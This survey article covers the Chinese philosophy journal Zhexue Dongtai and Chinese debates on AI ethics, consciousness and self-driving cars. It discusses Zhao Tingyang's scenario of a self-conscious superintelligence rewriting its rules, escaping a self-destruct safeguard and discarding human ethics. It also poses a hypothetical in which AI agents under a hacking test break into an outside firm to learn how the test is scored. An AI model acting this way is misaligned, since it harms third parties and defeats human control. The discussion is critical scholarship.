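# Zhexue Dongtai (Philosophical Trends) and Its Debates on Artificial Intelligence

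## What Zhexue Dongtai is and how AI entered its pages

Zhexue Dongtai (哲学动态, "Philosophical Trends") is a Chinese monthly philosophy journal run by the Institute of Philosophy at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), China's state academy for the humanities and social sciences. The journal covers all of philosophy, and artificial intelligence is one subject among many.

The journal's writers on AI have mostly discussed machines that nobody had built at the time. Several discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can handle the whole range of tasks humans can, rather than only those in one domain. The wider Chinese debate around the journal also covers machine consciousness, meaning subjective experience or awareness in an artificial system, and whether an AI could be a moral agent, meaning a being whose actions can be right or wrong and whom others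 can hold responsible for them.

### From internal bulletin to journal

*Dongtai* means roughly "developments" or "latest trends", and the journal started out as a news bulletin for philosophers. Chen Huimei and Xie Yingxing (2024), in *中國大陸「文化大革命」時期的華文雜誌創刊號*, describe a copy of its trial issue in a Taiwanese university library and quote the Institute's own chronology. According to the chronology, the journal began in 1963 as an irregular "internal" periodical (for readers inside official institutions) called *Guonei Zhexue Dongtai*, "Domestic Philosophical Trends". Publication stopped during the Cultural Revolution. The trial issue came out in December 1978, and regular publication began the next month. The journal got its own editorial office in 1982, went on open sale within China in 1984, dropped "Domestic" from its title in 1987 and opened to foreign readers in June 1991.

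In a 1999 write-up of a twentieth-anniversary meeting for the journal, Gan Chunsong gives a competing account that begins the journal's history in 1978 and dates foreign distribution to 1987. Chen and Xie find the Institute's version more useful. Unlike Gan's, it explains why the editors told readers in 1978 that the journal would "resume" publication.

That trial issue consisted almost entirely of other people's arguments. China was then in the middle of a national debate over whether practice is the test of truth, which mattered politically because some people treated Mao's words as the test. The issue contained a report of a conference on the subject, speeches by Deng Liqun, Zhou Yang and Wang Zisong, and a tally of similar discussions around the country. In a note to readers, the editors said they would be guided by Marxism-Leninism and Mao Zedong Thought in reporting on philosophical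 activity, enlivening debate and helping to bring about the "four modernisations", the state's development programme. They promised news of debates and of how the profession was organising itself, reports on Chinese research into foreign philosophy, and an index of articles published elsewhere. They also asked for short manuscripts.

Some of this survives in the present format. The distributor Oriprobe's *Philosophical Trends* page describes a mix of philosophical news from China and abroad, research essays, reviews and discussion. The journal also runs interviews, such as *走进康德,重新理解"人是什么"*, a conversation with the Kant scholar Li Qiuling for the 300th anniversary of Kant's birth. In 2020 it published a Marxist analysis of the pandemic by Niu Ziniu, whose abstract Tsinghua University's philosophy department reposted. Some Chinese journals use a form called the *bitan* (笔谈, "written conversation"),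 in which several authors each contribute a short piece on a common theme. Four articles on AGI in the September 2024 issue appear to be a *bitan*.

### Chinese AI ethics after 2017

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. It listed ethical norms, together with laws and regulations, among the "safeguard measures" for developing AI. Hou Naizhen (2022), in *中国国内のAI倫理研究の現状について*, a survey written at Hokkaido University for Japanese readers, counts about fifteen uses of the word "ethics" in the plan. Academic work on AI ethics and the number of bodies issuing principles then grew quickly. In June 2019 a national expert committee published eight governance principles, including fairness, privacy and shared responsibility. Tencent's researchers published a report on technology ethics in July, and a group of young scientists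 in Shanghai issued a declaration in August. The philosopher Yang Qingfeng objected that the Shanghai declaration turned ethical problems into technical ones.

The Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, a professional society, set up an AI ethics committee led by Chen Xiaoping on 26 May 2019. At the time of the survey, Hou could not find any concrete output from the committee, so the best guide to its outlook is a December 2019 article presenting Chen's own views. Chen grouped public worries into three categories.

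- **Loss of control over the technology.** Chen thought AI rule over humans impossible in the short term, with no firm evidence that it would ever come, and called for scientific research on the long-term risk in place of speculation.
- **Misuse.** This covers harm to users from immature or badly governed systems, including breaches of privacy and unfair treatment. Chen conceded that such harm was already happening, but held that slowing the industry would only delay the cure.
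- **Social disruption from wide use, above all unemployment.** Here Chen replied that firms were already struggling to fill repetitive jobs, and that applying AI was by now unavoidable.

Chen also said that the prospect of AI ruling humanity did not come from AI experts. That was wrong, since two months earlier Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, had published a book on losing control of AI.

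Hou's survey covers literature from July 2017 to January 2021, though Hou does not claim that it is complete. Hou sorts the literature into three debates, the first over whether AI has, or could have, *zhutixing* (主体性), "subjecthood". Hou points out that Chinese authors translate "moral agent" in two ways, as "one who acts morally" (道德行为者) or as "moral subject" (道德主体). A machine that merely behaves well might count as the former, but "subject" suggests an inner life, so an author who uses the second translation has already partly assumed that a machine without consciousness cannot qualify.

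Most writers in Hou's survey deny that present AI qualifies. Duan Weiwen called it a "pseudo-subject" in 2017 because it imitates the functions of a subject without will or self-awareness. Liu Yong'an argued in 2021 that the deciding criterion is phenomenal consciousness, the felt side of experience, and that AI has neither the organic body to produce it nor the emotions that moral awareness needs. Dai Yibin distinguished moral agents from moral patients, beings to whom others can owe something, a distinction the others tended to blur. Dai argued that a robot cannot be a moral agent because it has no mental states, but that it might still become a moral patient. Dai drew on the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who grounded ethics in the encounter with another's face, and treated the robot as a "quasi-other". The robot would gain that status only if it had language and either it actively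 engaged with people, as a care robot does, or people formed a meaningful bond with it.

Chen Xiaoping reported that participants in trials of Jia Jia, a conversational robot from the University of Science and Technology of China, did not mistake it for a human. They felt clearly that it was neither a person nor a thing, according to Chen, who later added that ordinary users seldom care whether a robot's displayed emotions are real. If so, people may start treating machines as moral patients well before philosophers agree on whether they should.

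The second debate began with an essay by JeeLoo Liu, first presented in English in 2017 and published in Chinese translation the following year. Liu compared Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, Kantian ethics, utilitarianism and Confucian ethics as rules that engineers might give a robot. She tested them mainly on the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. An Asimov robot may freeze, because a human will come to harm whether it acts or not. A utilitarian robot will sacrifice anyone, including its own passengers, if doing so produces the greatest overall benefit, and few people would buy a car that might sacrifice them. Liu preferred three Confucian rules.

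1. Loyalty (忠): the robot first of all fulfils its assigned role.
2. Reciprocity (恕): where it has another option, it does not impose on people what they would least want.
3. Humanity (仁): within those limits it helps people to improve morally, and it refuses to help with wicked plans.

So a robot tram driver would divert the tram, since driving is its job, while a robot bystander would do nothing. No Confucian robot would push a man off a footbridge to stop the tram.

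Fang Xudong objected to the first rule, arguing that a robot that puts its role first may be indifferent to everything outside it. This fits poorly with a tradition whose best-known moral example, in the *Mencius*, is the alarm anyone would feel at seeing a child about to fall into a well. Fang also thought that a machine forbidden to act on its own judgement would hardly be intelligent. Wu Tongli objected to the whole approach, calling it "ideal rule-ism", the belief that a designer can write rules for every moral situation in advance and that a robot which follows them strictly will avoid trouble. For Wu, an AI that can judge a situation for itself and adjust its rules is already autonomous enough to count as a moral agent. Both critics have a point about rigidity, but Liu's caution has a practical justification. A robot that stays inside its role is easier to predict, and Wu's alternative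 requires people to trust the machine's judgement before anyone has shown that it deserves trust.

Hou's last debate is about the relationship between humans and AI. Some Confucian scholars adapted an old argument about what separates humans from beasts. Fu Changzhen, for example, argued that empathy separates humans from robots, since a robot's emotions are probably only reactions to situations. Others started from the idea that all things form one body. Peng Guoxiang used this idea to argue that fear of AI rests on human-centredness and that a conscious AI might turn out to be a friend. This is possible, but the unity of all things gives no reason to think it more likely than the alternative.

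By 2024 the field had moved closer to regulation. Yue Jin's *人工智能伦理* (2024), a review in another Chinese journal, organises the scholarship around risk regulation, the extension of theory and practical difficulties, with no heading for subjecthood.

### The journal's AI articles

Du Yanyong published an article on AI safety in the journal in September 2016, ten months before the State Council issued its national AI plan. By Hou's summary, Du proposed designing ethics into AI products, limiting where people may use AI, and limiting how intelligent it becomes. The last limit, taken seriously, would rule out AGI. Du's reason for these measures was that AI would bring unforeseeable risks even if it never overtook humans, as Stephen Hawking feared it would.

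From 2018 onwards, reference lists and index records confirm these articles:

- **April 2018:** Zhao Tingyang, *人工智能"革命"的"近忧"和"远虑"* ("Near Worries and Distant Concerns of the AI 'Revolution'"), on the danger of self-conscious machines.
- **September 2024:** Liu Wei, *通用人工智能的现实困境* ("The Practical Predicament of AGI"), on the obstacles to building it.
- **September 2024:** Liu Yongmou, *通用人工智能的复杂面孔* ("The Complex Faces of AGI"), on the lack of an agreed definition.
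- **September 2024:** Yan Hongxiu, *论通用人工智能之"通"* ("On the 'General' in AGI"), on what generality would require.
- **September 2024:** Duan Weiwen, *走向通用人工智能之路与人类智能的可塑性重建* ("The Road to AGI and Rebuilding the Plasticity of Human Intelligence"), on how people should respond.

These records are certainly incomplete. They omit Yu Lu and Wang Liang's work on building moral judgement into machines, and they contain nothing from 2025 or 2026. The monthly published four articles on AGI in a single issue, so it has probably returned to the subject since.

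None of the confirmed articles is mainly about machine consciousness, although Chinese authors have been writing about it elsewhere. *生成式人工智能具有意识吗?* (You Yang and Liu Qi, 2024, in *Lilun Yuekan*) reviews neuroscientific theories and measures of consciousness and uses one of the theories, the temporo-spatial theory, to explain why generative AI is not conscious and how it might become so. *人工意识* (2025), a popular essay by the Peking University computer scientist Lin Zuoquan, reports that in opinion surveys most of the public thinks chatbots are conscious, while most experts think they are not.

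### The state academy and the grants

CASS is a state body, and its leaders say openly what they want from journals. In May 2025 Gao Xiang, its president and Communist Party secretary, addressed a meeting attended by the editors of nearly a hundred journals. According to the conference report *人工智能赋能学术期刊高质量发展* (2025), he said journals should lead the direction of scholarship, stimulate innovation and spread new thinking. He also called them a key link in building China's "independent knowledge system" and a vehicle of its soft power. The Marxism Research Network's *2025 Development Report on Philosophical Research* (available in an unofficial English translation) describes the country's philosophers as guided by Xi Jinping Thought and names intelligent technology as a new challenge for them.

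This is useful background, but general statements of purpose don't show that an official vetted a particular article, such as Zhao's essay, or that the academy agrees with it. The September 2024 issue also suggests that the journal has no single position on AGI. In their abstracts, Liu Wei describes current AI as confined to formal calculation in closed environments, while Duan Weiwen, who works at the Institute itself, calls AGI a goal that developers can keep getting closer to.

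State funding is just as visible. Liu Wei and Liu Yongmou each acknowledge a major-project grant from the National Social Science Fund, the main national funder for these disciplines, and Yan Hongxiu acknowledges one from the Ministry of Education. Duan's article lists no grant. These acknowledgements show that public funders wanted research in these areas, but not that they wanted a particular answer. Such acknowledgements are also ordinary in the field. Yue and You and Liu, writing in other journals, also name the National Social Science Fund.

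### Standing and influence

The journal has good formal standing. According to its index record, it is in the Chinese Social Sciences Citation Index (CSSCI), a selective database that tracks citations among China's leading humanities and social science journals, and on Peking University's list of core journals. The university's philosophy department also includes it in *哲学系常用电子期刊*, a list of electronic journals its members commonly use.

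There is little evidence that people act on the journal's AI articles, or even cite them much. Its impact factor in the same index is 0.224, which on the usual definition means about one citation a year for every four or five recent articles. The journals that published Yue's review and You and Liu's article score 0.848 and 0.565. But those are general social science journals, and philosophers tend to cite slowly and to cite books, so the gap is a poor measure of reputation. The only citation count available for a single article is for Liu Wei's, which had one citation.

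Hou's survey is better evidence because it shows what one outside reader thought worth reporting. It presented Du's and Zhao's arguments to a Japanese audience. But their articles are the only two from *Zhexue Dongtai* among the eighteen Chinese journal articles in its reference list. Three are from *Chuanshan Xuekan*, which printed papers from a Confucian debating contest about robots.

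## Zhao Tingyang's argument that self-conscious machines are the real danger

Zhao Tingyang works at the Institute of Philosophy, which publishes *Zhexue Dongtai*, and is best known for his political philosophy. He thinks AI becomes a mortal threat only once it is conscious of itself, and that most people fear the wrong thing about it. In his view, a machine without self-consciousness remains a tool, however many tasks it does better than humans. He wrote about the danger in the journal's April 2018 issue, developed the argument in another journal in 2019 and published a book on it in 2022.

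Jeffrey Ding, then a graduate student at Oxford, translated a long essay by Zhao for ChinAI, a newsletter of translated Chinese writing on AI. In *The Bostrom of China?*, Ding compares Zhao to Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), but does not name the Chinese original. It is almost certainly the April 2018 article, because the author and subject are the same and Zhao divides the risks into near-term and long-term ones, as in the article's title.

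### Near worries and distant concerns

According to Ding, Zhao lists four near-term worries about AI. Self-driving cars pose a paradox, which Zhao distinguishes from the trolley problem. AI may also cause unemployment, and Zhao argues that Marx failed to predict high technology. The other two worries are that AI may alienate people from one another and that armies may use it in weapons.

In later writing Zhao plays down unemployment, because earlier technological revolutions created new jobs as they destroyed old ones. (That record is less reassuring if machines can do the new jobs too.) He worries more about people losing the experience of work, and more still about a technical system that meets everyone's needs. People would then no longer need one another, and he expects they would also lose interest in one another.

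These problems are about how people use machines, and people could in principle solve them by choosing differently. The distant concern is superintelligence. Zhou reports in *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, a review of the 2022 book, that Zhao defines superintelligence as a self-conscious machine that is more capable than general AI. Zhou welcomes the book as a fresh perspective and a sign of what Chinese philosophy can offer on modern technology.

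Zhao treats superintelligence as an ontological problem, one about what kinds of beings exist and on what terms. Ethics asks how people should act and usually assumes that people make the rules, but a self-conscious superintelligence could rewrite its own programs and society's norms to suit itself. Zhao calls the resulting threat to humanity "de-existence", in Zhou's translation.

Zhao sees dangers other than extinction. He argues that even a kind superintelligence would rule the people it protected, and that they would have given up sovereignty over their own existence. He compares creating such a machine with the creation story, in which God could safely make beings with free will because God remained infinitely more powerful than they were, whereas humans would be making something more powerful than themselves.

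This is the best part of Zhao's case because it does not require the machine to be malicious. But it does not depend on consciousness either, since people who could no longer overrule a system would have lost control of it whether or not it was conscious.

### What Zhao would forbid

Zhao draws his basic limit on technology from the *Book of Changes*, an ancient Chinese classic. He argues that people make things so that life can continue and flourish (*shengsheng*, 生生), so nobody should develop a technology capable of destroying humanity or its civilisation. He also proposes several safeguards for superintelligence, which Ding summarises.

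- **Abundant energy.** Humans and the AI should have an almost boundless supply, for instance from very efficient solar power, so that they do not compete for resources.
- **A self-destruct device.** An AI that tries to modify its programming should destroy itself. In a later version the device also goes off if the AI tries to delete the device.
- **A new world politics.** Zhao calls for a *tianxia* (天下, "all under heaven") system, a political order that takes the whole world as its unit and could restrain dangerous technology everywhere.

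Zhao concedes that a machine able to reflect on itself might find a way round the self-destruct device, and that destroying the machine would also be a disaster if people had come to depend on it for survival. He concludes that the only sure method is to prohibit all-powerful AI capable of self-reflection.

The case for *tianxia* rests on the problem that each company or state may gain by pressing ahead even when all would be safer if everyone stopped. This describes a race well, but under Zhao's remedy, safety depends on a world order that does not exist. A narrower agreement would be easier to reach. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) mentions an open letter, supported by some AI pioneers, that calls for a temporary "prohibition" on superintelligence. Zhao sounds no more confident than he did in 2018. In an endorsement of Yang Qingfeng's book on superintelligence, which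 Fudan University (2026) posted in June, he wrote that every response has shortcomings and may fail, and hoped that time would wait for humanity.

### Why language and reflection carry the argument

Zhao (2019), in *How Could AI Develop Its Self-consciousness?*, locates the danger in AI's "self-consciousness rather than its capacity". The article appeared in the *Journal of Dialectics of Nature*, a Chinese journal on the philosophy and history of science. Qin Zizhong (2022), in *人工智能的心智及其限度* ("Mind and Limits of Artificial Intelligence"), quotes its key passage on what consciousness does. Together with the abstract and Zhao's later writing, the passage gives this argument:

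1. Present AI is a Turing machine, the mathematical model of a device that carries out fixed rules step by step. However powerful it becomes, it cannot change those rules by itself.
2. A conscious mind can make anything at all an object of thought, and it can also make itself one of those objects. It can therefore examine its own rules and find out where their limits lie.
3. Human language has the same reach. People can use it to talk about everything, including the language itself, as when someone writes an English grammar in English.
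4. A machine that invented a language equal to human language could describe its own system as a whole, and could then remake that system with new rules.
5. No rule that its designers had given it would bind it any longer, so it could do whatever it wished.

Zhao's argument requires a machine to have both language and reflection. Without reflection, a machine could discuss everything except its own rules, and would still have to follow them. Reflection alone would not be enough, because a machine that could inspect itself only in terms its designers had supplied could not think of rules that those terms left out.

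Zhao adds that AI would be most dangerous if it learned human desires, emotions and values, because all hostility comes from them. This contradicts the common hope that a machine with human values would be safe. Elsewhere he cites the Monkey King from the classic Chinese novel *Journey to the West*, who still worried the gods after they had shut him under a mountain and stopped being a threat only when he attained Buddhahood. Zhao hopes that superintelligence, if it arrives, will have no desires.

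Zhao draws on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 to argue that a Turing machine cannot reflect on itself. Gödel gave every formula and proof in a formal system of arithmetic a code number, so that a statement about numbers could also be a statement about formulas. He then constructed a sentence, G, that amounts to "G has no proof in this system". If the system is consistent, G has no proof in it and is therefore true. Zhao interprets this as Gödel forcing the system to reflect on itself, which it would never have done unaided. By analogy, Zhao thinks a machine is unlikely to become self-aware unless scientists build in that ability.

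Gödel's theorem does not support this. G is an ordinary sentence of arithmetic that the system could already express before Gödel's proof. Stephen Kleene's 1938 recursion theorem implies that a program can obtain a copy of its own code and compute with it. A program can also overwrite stored code, including its own, wherever the computer permits. Self-reference is therefore easy to achieve, and the difficulty of doing something clever with it is a matter of capability.

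One of Zhao's examples is also outdated. He thought that a Turing machine, if asked for the last digit of pi, would calculate forever because it could not set a hopeless question aside as people do. Present-day chatbots run on the same kind of computer, but they answer that there is no last digit.

Zhao's claim that a machine crosses an important line when it begins to examine and remake itself does not depend on Gödel. He distinguishes a technological upgrade, which improves what a thing does, from an existential upgrade, which turns it into a higher kind of being. Yang Qingfeng (2025), in *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析*, similarly sees a break where a tool becomes an agent, rather than one smooth path from narrow AI to superintelligence. By contrast, Wei Yidong (2025), in *人工智能发展如何抉择*, describes a "quasi-mind" stage between mindless machines and conscious ones. If Wei is right, it will be hard to tell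 when Zhao's prohibition should take effect.

### Whether a machine must be self-conscious to be dangerous

Zhao holds that humans can control any machine that lacks self-awareness. The whole argument depends on this, and it is probably false.

A very capable system with a badly chosen goal could be dangerous without being aware of itself. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more information and more access, and without being stopped. A sufficiently capable system will find this out the way a chess program finds out that it should take a queen. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires only that an intellect far exceed the best human minds across many very general kinds of thinking. Some Chinese scientists also attribute the danger to capability. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes a 2024 interview in which Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese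 Academy of Sciences, traces the threat to a level of intelligence that "may be far beyond humans".

Suppose, on a smaller scale, that a company is testing how well its AI agents can break into computers, and the agents attack an outside firm because its files might show how the test is scored. Their skill at breaking into computers and the training that had pushed them towards high scores would be enough to explain the attack, without assuming that they were conscious.

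Zhao could fairly reply that such a break-in would not threaten humanity. But he claims that people can control any machine without self-awareness, and here they would have failed to. He could also reply that the agents would already be self-conscious in his sense, since they would be treating the rules of their own test as something to investigate. But then self-consciousness would be a skill, and there would be no contrast between it and capacity. Zhao's abstract supports this reading, since he describes what AI would need as "a capacity for reflection".

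In his later writing, Zhao comes close to conceding that a machine can be dangerous without self-consciousness. He argues that an AI with preferences will have prejudices and will want the power to act on them. This argument applies to any skilled machine with preferences, whether or not it can survey its whole system. Zhao's hope for a mind that wants nothing does not help much either, because developers build AI to get things done and so train it to favour some outcomes over others.

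A narrower claim still holds, that a system is harder to control if it can examine and rewrite its own rules, because it can also rewrite any safeguards its designers put among them. This is a good reason to watch for self-modification, but not to relax about powerful systems that lack it. A ban on only self-conscious machines might well allow agents like those in the example.

Qin broadly accepts Zhao's definition of self-consciousness but objects that Zhao shows neither how an AI would become self-conscious nor how to test whether it had. Qin also thinks Zhao asks too much of language, because a machine may only need to be able to express enough things rather than everything.

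Qin's own test is based on how a machine weighs its task against damage to itself. In Qin's example, a robot forest ranger chooses between plans that earn 0 to 10 points for the task and lose up to 10 for self-inflicted damage. One plan earns all 10 points but wrecks the robot's program, for a total of 0. Another earns 6 and loses 1. A robot that always picks the self-destructive plan has no self-consciousness, by Qin's standard. At the next stage, the robot might choose between a plan that earns 5 points with no damage and one that earns 8 but loses 3 for damage. The totals are equal, so if the robot has learned for itself to prefer the plan without damage, Qin concludes that it values itself, at least functionally. The full test also requires that independent judges be unable to tell the robot's work from an ordinary person's.

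Qin offers this test as a first sketch, but a robot could pass it merely because training had made it avoid damage, which requires no awareness. The test is also a poor guide to safety, because a robot that fails it pursues its task regardless of damage to itself and may be more dangerous to bystanders than one that passes.

### Whether people and conscious machines could live together

In *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society* (2023), Wang Xiaoyang and Ma Xun of Xiamen University are much more hopeful than Zhao, though they do not mention him. They start from functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. They compare a mental state to a mousetrap, which can be made of any material as long as it turns free mice into caught mice. If pain is whatever state is caused by injury and causes pain behaviour, then a human, a dog or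 a suitably organised computer could have it.

Wang and Ma defend this against the standard objections. The philosopher John Searle imagined someone in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for shuffling the characters, without understanding any of them. He concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Wang and Ma reply that a future robot might connect the words it hears with what it sees and with its own plans, and that such a robot should count as understanding the words. This is a reasonable answer because the person in the room has no such connections, though Searle would say that adding a camera only gives that person more symbols to shuffle.

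Some philosophers use Gödel's work to argue that the mind must be more than a machine, because people can see the truth of sentences like G that a machine cannot prove. Wang and Ma's answer to this is weaker. They respond that neural networks may acquire something like human intuition, but a neural network runs on an ordinary computer, so any limit on Turing machines applies to it as well. A better answer would be that nobody has shown that humans escape the limit.

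Functionalism lets Wang and Ma claim only that AI consciousness is possible. Critics doubt that a system with all the right functions would feel anything, and Wang and Ma answer that the dispute is unsettled, so nobody should conclude that AI cannot be conscious. This is fair, but an unsettled dispute does not prove that AI can be conscious. None of this weakens Zhao's argument, which depends on reflection and does not require machines to feel. If anything, functionalism helps him, because it removes one reason to think a self-conscious machine could never exist. The closest *Zhexue Dongtai* seems to have come to an article on machine consciousness is a piece on wordless feelings by Wang and Lin Songchi, which Wang and Ma listed in 2023 as forthcoming there.

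Wang and Ma also argue, oddly, that superintelligence is possible but AGI is not, because no clear line separates human intelligence from a machine equivalent. However, a vague line does not rule out the cases near it, just as balding men exist even though nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald.

Wang and Ma contrast two kinds of future society. A "homo-intelligence" society has room for only one advanced kind of intelligence, and each new kind destroys and replaces the last. In a "hetero-intelligence" society, several kinds coexist and all can gain. Wang and Ma admit that humans would have no advantage in a fight with superintelligence, so they want to prepare for coexistence early. They recommend laws, independent ethics reviews and a global body for the ethics of technology. They would also drop the principle that AI may only obey people, and give machines compassion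 and as much human wisdom and consciousness as possible.

Zhao would regard that last step as close to the worst thing anyone could do. He argues that people disagree about values, so a machine that adopted one set would turn against those who held another. He also argues that a self-conscious machine would delete a code of ethics that served only humans, treating it as a virus. Zhao is right that people have used their values to justify a great deal of cruelty. But compassion also helps restrain them, and a powerful machine that cared about nothing human would have no reason to leave people alone when they were in its way.

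Wang and Ma do not show why a superintelligence would choose coexistence. Cooperation appeals to both sides when each has something the other wants and cannot easily take. Humans might have little to offer a machine that did everything better, but they would still hold land and energy it could use. Zhao's demand for boundless energy at least removes one of these reasons for conflict.

Han Shuifa (2019), a philosopher at Peking University, objects to the idea that machines will improve while humans stay the same. In *人工智能时代的人文主义* ("Humanism in the Age of Artificial Intelligence"), Han argues that people will also develop, partly through gene editing and links between brains and computers. If the earliest modern humans had refused cooked food, houses and clothes because these would change human nature and make people unequal, nobody today would be able to debate AI. Han adds that humans still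 design AI and decide its direction, and sees this as the strongest reason for confidence. Duan Weiwen has likewise advised against dwelling on fear.

But people take decades to grow up, while developers can replace an AI model within months. Han also acknowledges that someone could build a back door into a brain link and control a person directly. Zhao does not accept gene editing as a remedy because he expects a privileged few to keep the enhancements for themselves, and he thinks the resulting wars might destroy humanity before any superintelligence did. Han proposes to address the inequality by giving everyone access, which is a good aim but leaves open who would pay.

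Han does share one of Zhao's doubts. An artificial agent that can copy itself can presumably also upgrade the programs people imposed on it, and it may discard any moral rules in them.

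## Whether moral judgement can be built into machines

Han and Zhao both suspect that a machine able to rewrite its own programs would throw out any moral rules people had given it. Two articles in *Zhexue Dongtai* consider how to give a machine moral judgement in the first place. In October 2019 Yu Lu examined a mathematical rule for self-driving cars. In May 2023 Wang Liang, in *情境适应性人工智能道德决策何以可能* ("How Context-Adaptive Moral Decision-Making by AI Is Possible"), argued that machines should learn virtue from good examples and from experience. Wang is mostly right about the limits of fixed rules, but the alternative still requires people to decide in advance what counts as good.

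### A Rawlsian rule for crashes

In *自动驾驶汽车的罗尔斯式算法* ("A Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars"), Yu asks whether "maximin" can settle trolley problems. Maximin means choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. John Rawls used it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined people choosing principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they would hold in it, and argued that they would protect themselves against ending up at the bottom.

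The philosopher Derek Leben applied the idea to cars in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017). When a crash is unavoidable, the car estimates each person's chance of survival under each possible action. It then takes the action that a self-interested person would agree to from a fair starting position. Leben assumes this is the maximin action, the one that makes the lowest chance of survival as high as possible. Li Dashan's *Autonomous Vehicles Without High Order Moral Algorithms* (2023) illustrates the calculation with one passenger and one pedestrian.

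| Action | Passenger's chance | Pedestrian's chance | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Turn left | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Turn right | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The car turns right because 0.4 is the highest figure in the last column. If two actions tie, Leben compares the next worst-off person under each, a tie-break called leximin.

Turning right also gives the highest total (1.1, against 0.9 for each of the others), so a utilitarian car would do the same. The two approaches can disagree when more people are involved. Suppose a crash involves five people. Action A gives one of them a survival chance of 0.1 and the other four 0.9 each, while action B gives all five 0.2. A maximin car would pick B, because the lowest survival chance is 0.2 under B and 0.1 under A. But the expected number of deaths is 4.0 under B and 1.3 under A.

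A self-interested person seems to have little reason to agree to this. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the five would have a 74% chance of surviving under A and a 20% chance under B. The economist John Harsanyi made a similar objection to Rawls in the 1970s. Rawls could answer that people behind his veil have no basis for estimating probabilities, but Leben's car starts by estimating them.

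Geoff Keeling rejects Leben's rule in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017). Feldhaus (2026) sets out the dispute in *On Rawlsian Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*. Keeling points out that Rawls lifts the veil of ignorance in stages, and that people have full information by the time they apply rules to particular cases. Rawls also recommended maximin only under special conditions, which Keeling thinks crashes do not meet. Keeling also objects that the rule gives too much weight to whoever is worst off, since it would save one passenger's life even if that left any number of pedestrians with lifelong injuries.

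Leben replies that such a case is highly improbable and that he would rather be an injured pedestrian than a dead passenger. Feldhaus answers that not everyone shares this preference, since some people who are suffering severely choose assisted death. The appeal to improbability does not help much either, because Leben designed the rule for improbable cases.

An experiment on the veil of ignorance does not settle the matter. Xu Yingjin (2022), in *边沁、罗尔斯与分配正义的算法化研究* ("Bentham, Rawls and Turning Distributive Justice into Algorithms"), cites research by Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman with about 6,000 participants. Asked about pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a tram and save five people, 24% chose to sacrifice him, compared with 38% when a veil hid who was who. Xu concludes that Rawls's veil leads people towards utilitarianism. But Leben's rule also favours pushing the man.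 Someone dies either way, so the worst outcomes tie, and the second worst-off person survives only if the man falls.

Wang Liang cites Yu's article as raising serious doubts about Leben's approach. Li also cites it, but as part of a Chinese literature in which, according to Li, the Rawlsian algorithm is fairly widely accepted.

### Whether cars need such a rule

Li thinks cars should have no rule of this kind. Li distinguishes algorithms that make a car a good driver, such as those for reading traffic lights or giving way to ambulances, from "high-order" moral algorithms that choose between lives. In the tunnel problem, a pedestrian runs out at the mouth of a tunnel, and the car must hit either the pedestrian or a barrier. Li replies that road signs tell drivers to slow down a kilometre before a motorway tunnel, and that a car without time to stop can still brake. Li compares the car to a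 cleaning robot that has to move a full bucket to reach a dirty patch of floor. The robot needs to carry the bucket without spilling it, but doesn't need a theory comparing dirty floors with wet ones.

Luo Yuzhong and Mei Qijun (2026) object in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Function Without High-Order Moral Algorithms?* that better engineering will reduce crashes but not eliminate them. A lorry may lose control and come straight at the car. A manufacturer that gives the car no policy for this has still made a choice, and others may hold it responsible for the result. This is a good reply, although Li is surely right that brakes and sensors will save more lives than any moral theory about whom to hit.

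Luo and Mei want governments to impose one standard on every car, with four principles in order of priority:

1. Everyone has an equal right to life.
2. People who obey the traffic rules come before people who break them.
3. The car does the least harm.
4. If the harms are equal, the car keeps to its course.

They accept that such a car would hit a larger group of rule-breakers to spare a smaller group of rule-followers. It would presumably hit five small children who had run into the road rather than one adult on a crossing. An exception for children would avoid this, but Germany's 2021 law on self-driving cars, which Luo and Mei cite, forbids weighting lives by personal characteristics. Almost any short list of principles will produce cases like this, which is Wang Liang's main reason for seeking a different approach.

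### Why fixed rules and sums run out

Wang borrows a distinction between top-down and bottom-up machine ethics from Wendell Wallach and colleagues. In the top-down approach, programmers choose a moral theory and write it into the machine, while in the bottom-up approach the machine learns how to behave from examples or experience.

Top-down rules have had some success. Researchers have translated duties into formal logic that a computer can check, and one team built a robot that could refuse an order to walk forward. Wang accepts that this works where the rules are explicit and the situation is simple. But moral decisions also draw on emotion and intuition, and nobody can write a rule for every situation, so even a machine that held every existing rule would meet cases its designers had not foreseen. It might also face two duties that conflict, and ranking duties in advance can create new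 problems.

Utilitarian programs compare consequences. One early design adds up the pleasure and pain that each action would cause:

Total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability)

A care robot deciding whether to play music might estimate a 0.9 probability of giving a patient 2 units of pleasure a minute for 30 minutes, which has an expected value of 54. It might also estimate a 0.5 probability of annoying a neighbour by 3 units a minute for 20 minutes, which has an expected value of −30. The total is 24, so the robot would play the music unless another action scored higher.

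Wang objects that no machine has complete information about consequences. That is true, but it applies to every method, and the formula includes probability because outcomes are uncertain. Wang's objection about measurement is better. Christopher Cloos planned three versions of a utilitarian robot, the Utilibot. The first would calculate well-being from physical health, the second would add psychological experience, and the third would add social relationships. Doctors can measure much of what the first version needs. The later versions would cover more of what people care about, but the factors they add are harder to measure.

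Wang also thinks that trolley problems have misled the field, because they fix the outcome of each choice in advance. Real drivers face sudden changes and uncertain results, and new technology can unsettle the moral standards people would apply. Wang cites the Moral Machine, an online survey of millions of people in 233 countries and territories, as evidence of how complicated real decisions are. This is an odd choice, since the survey itself consisted of trolley-style dilemmas.

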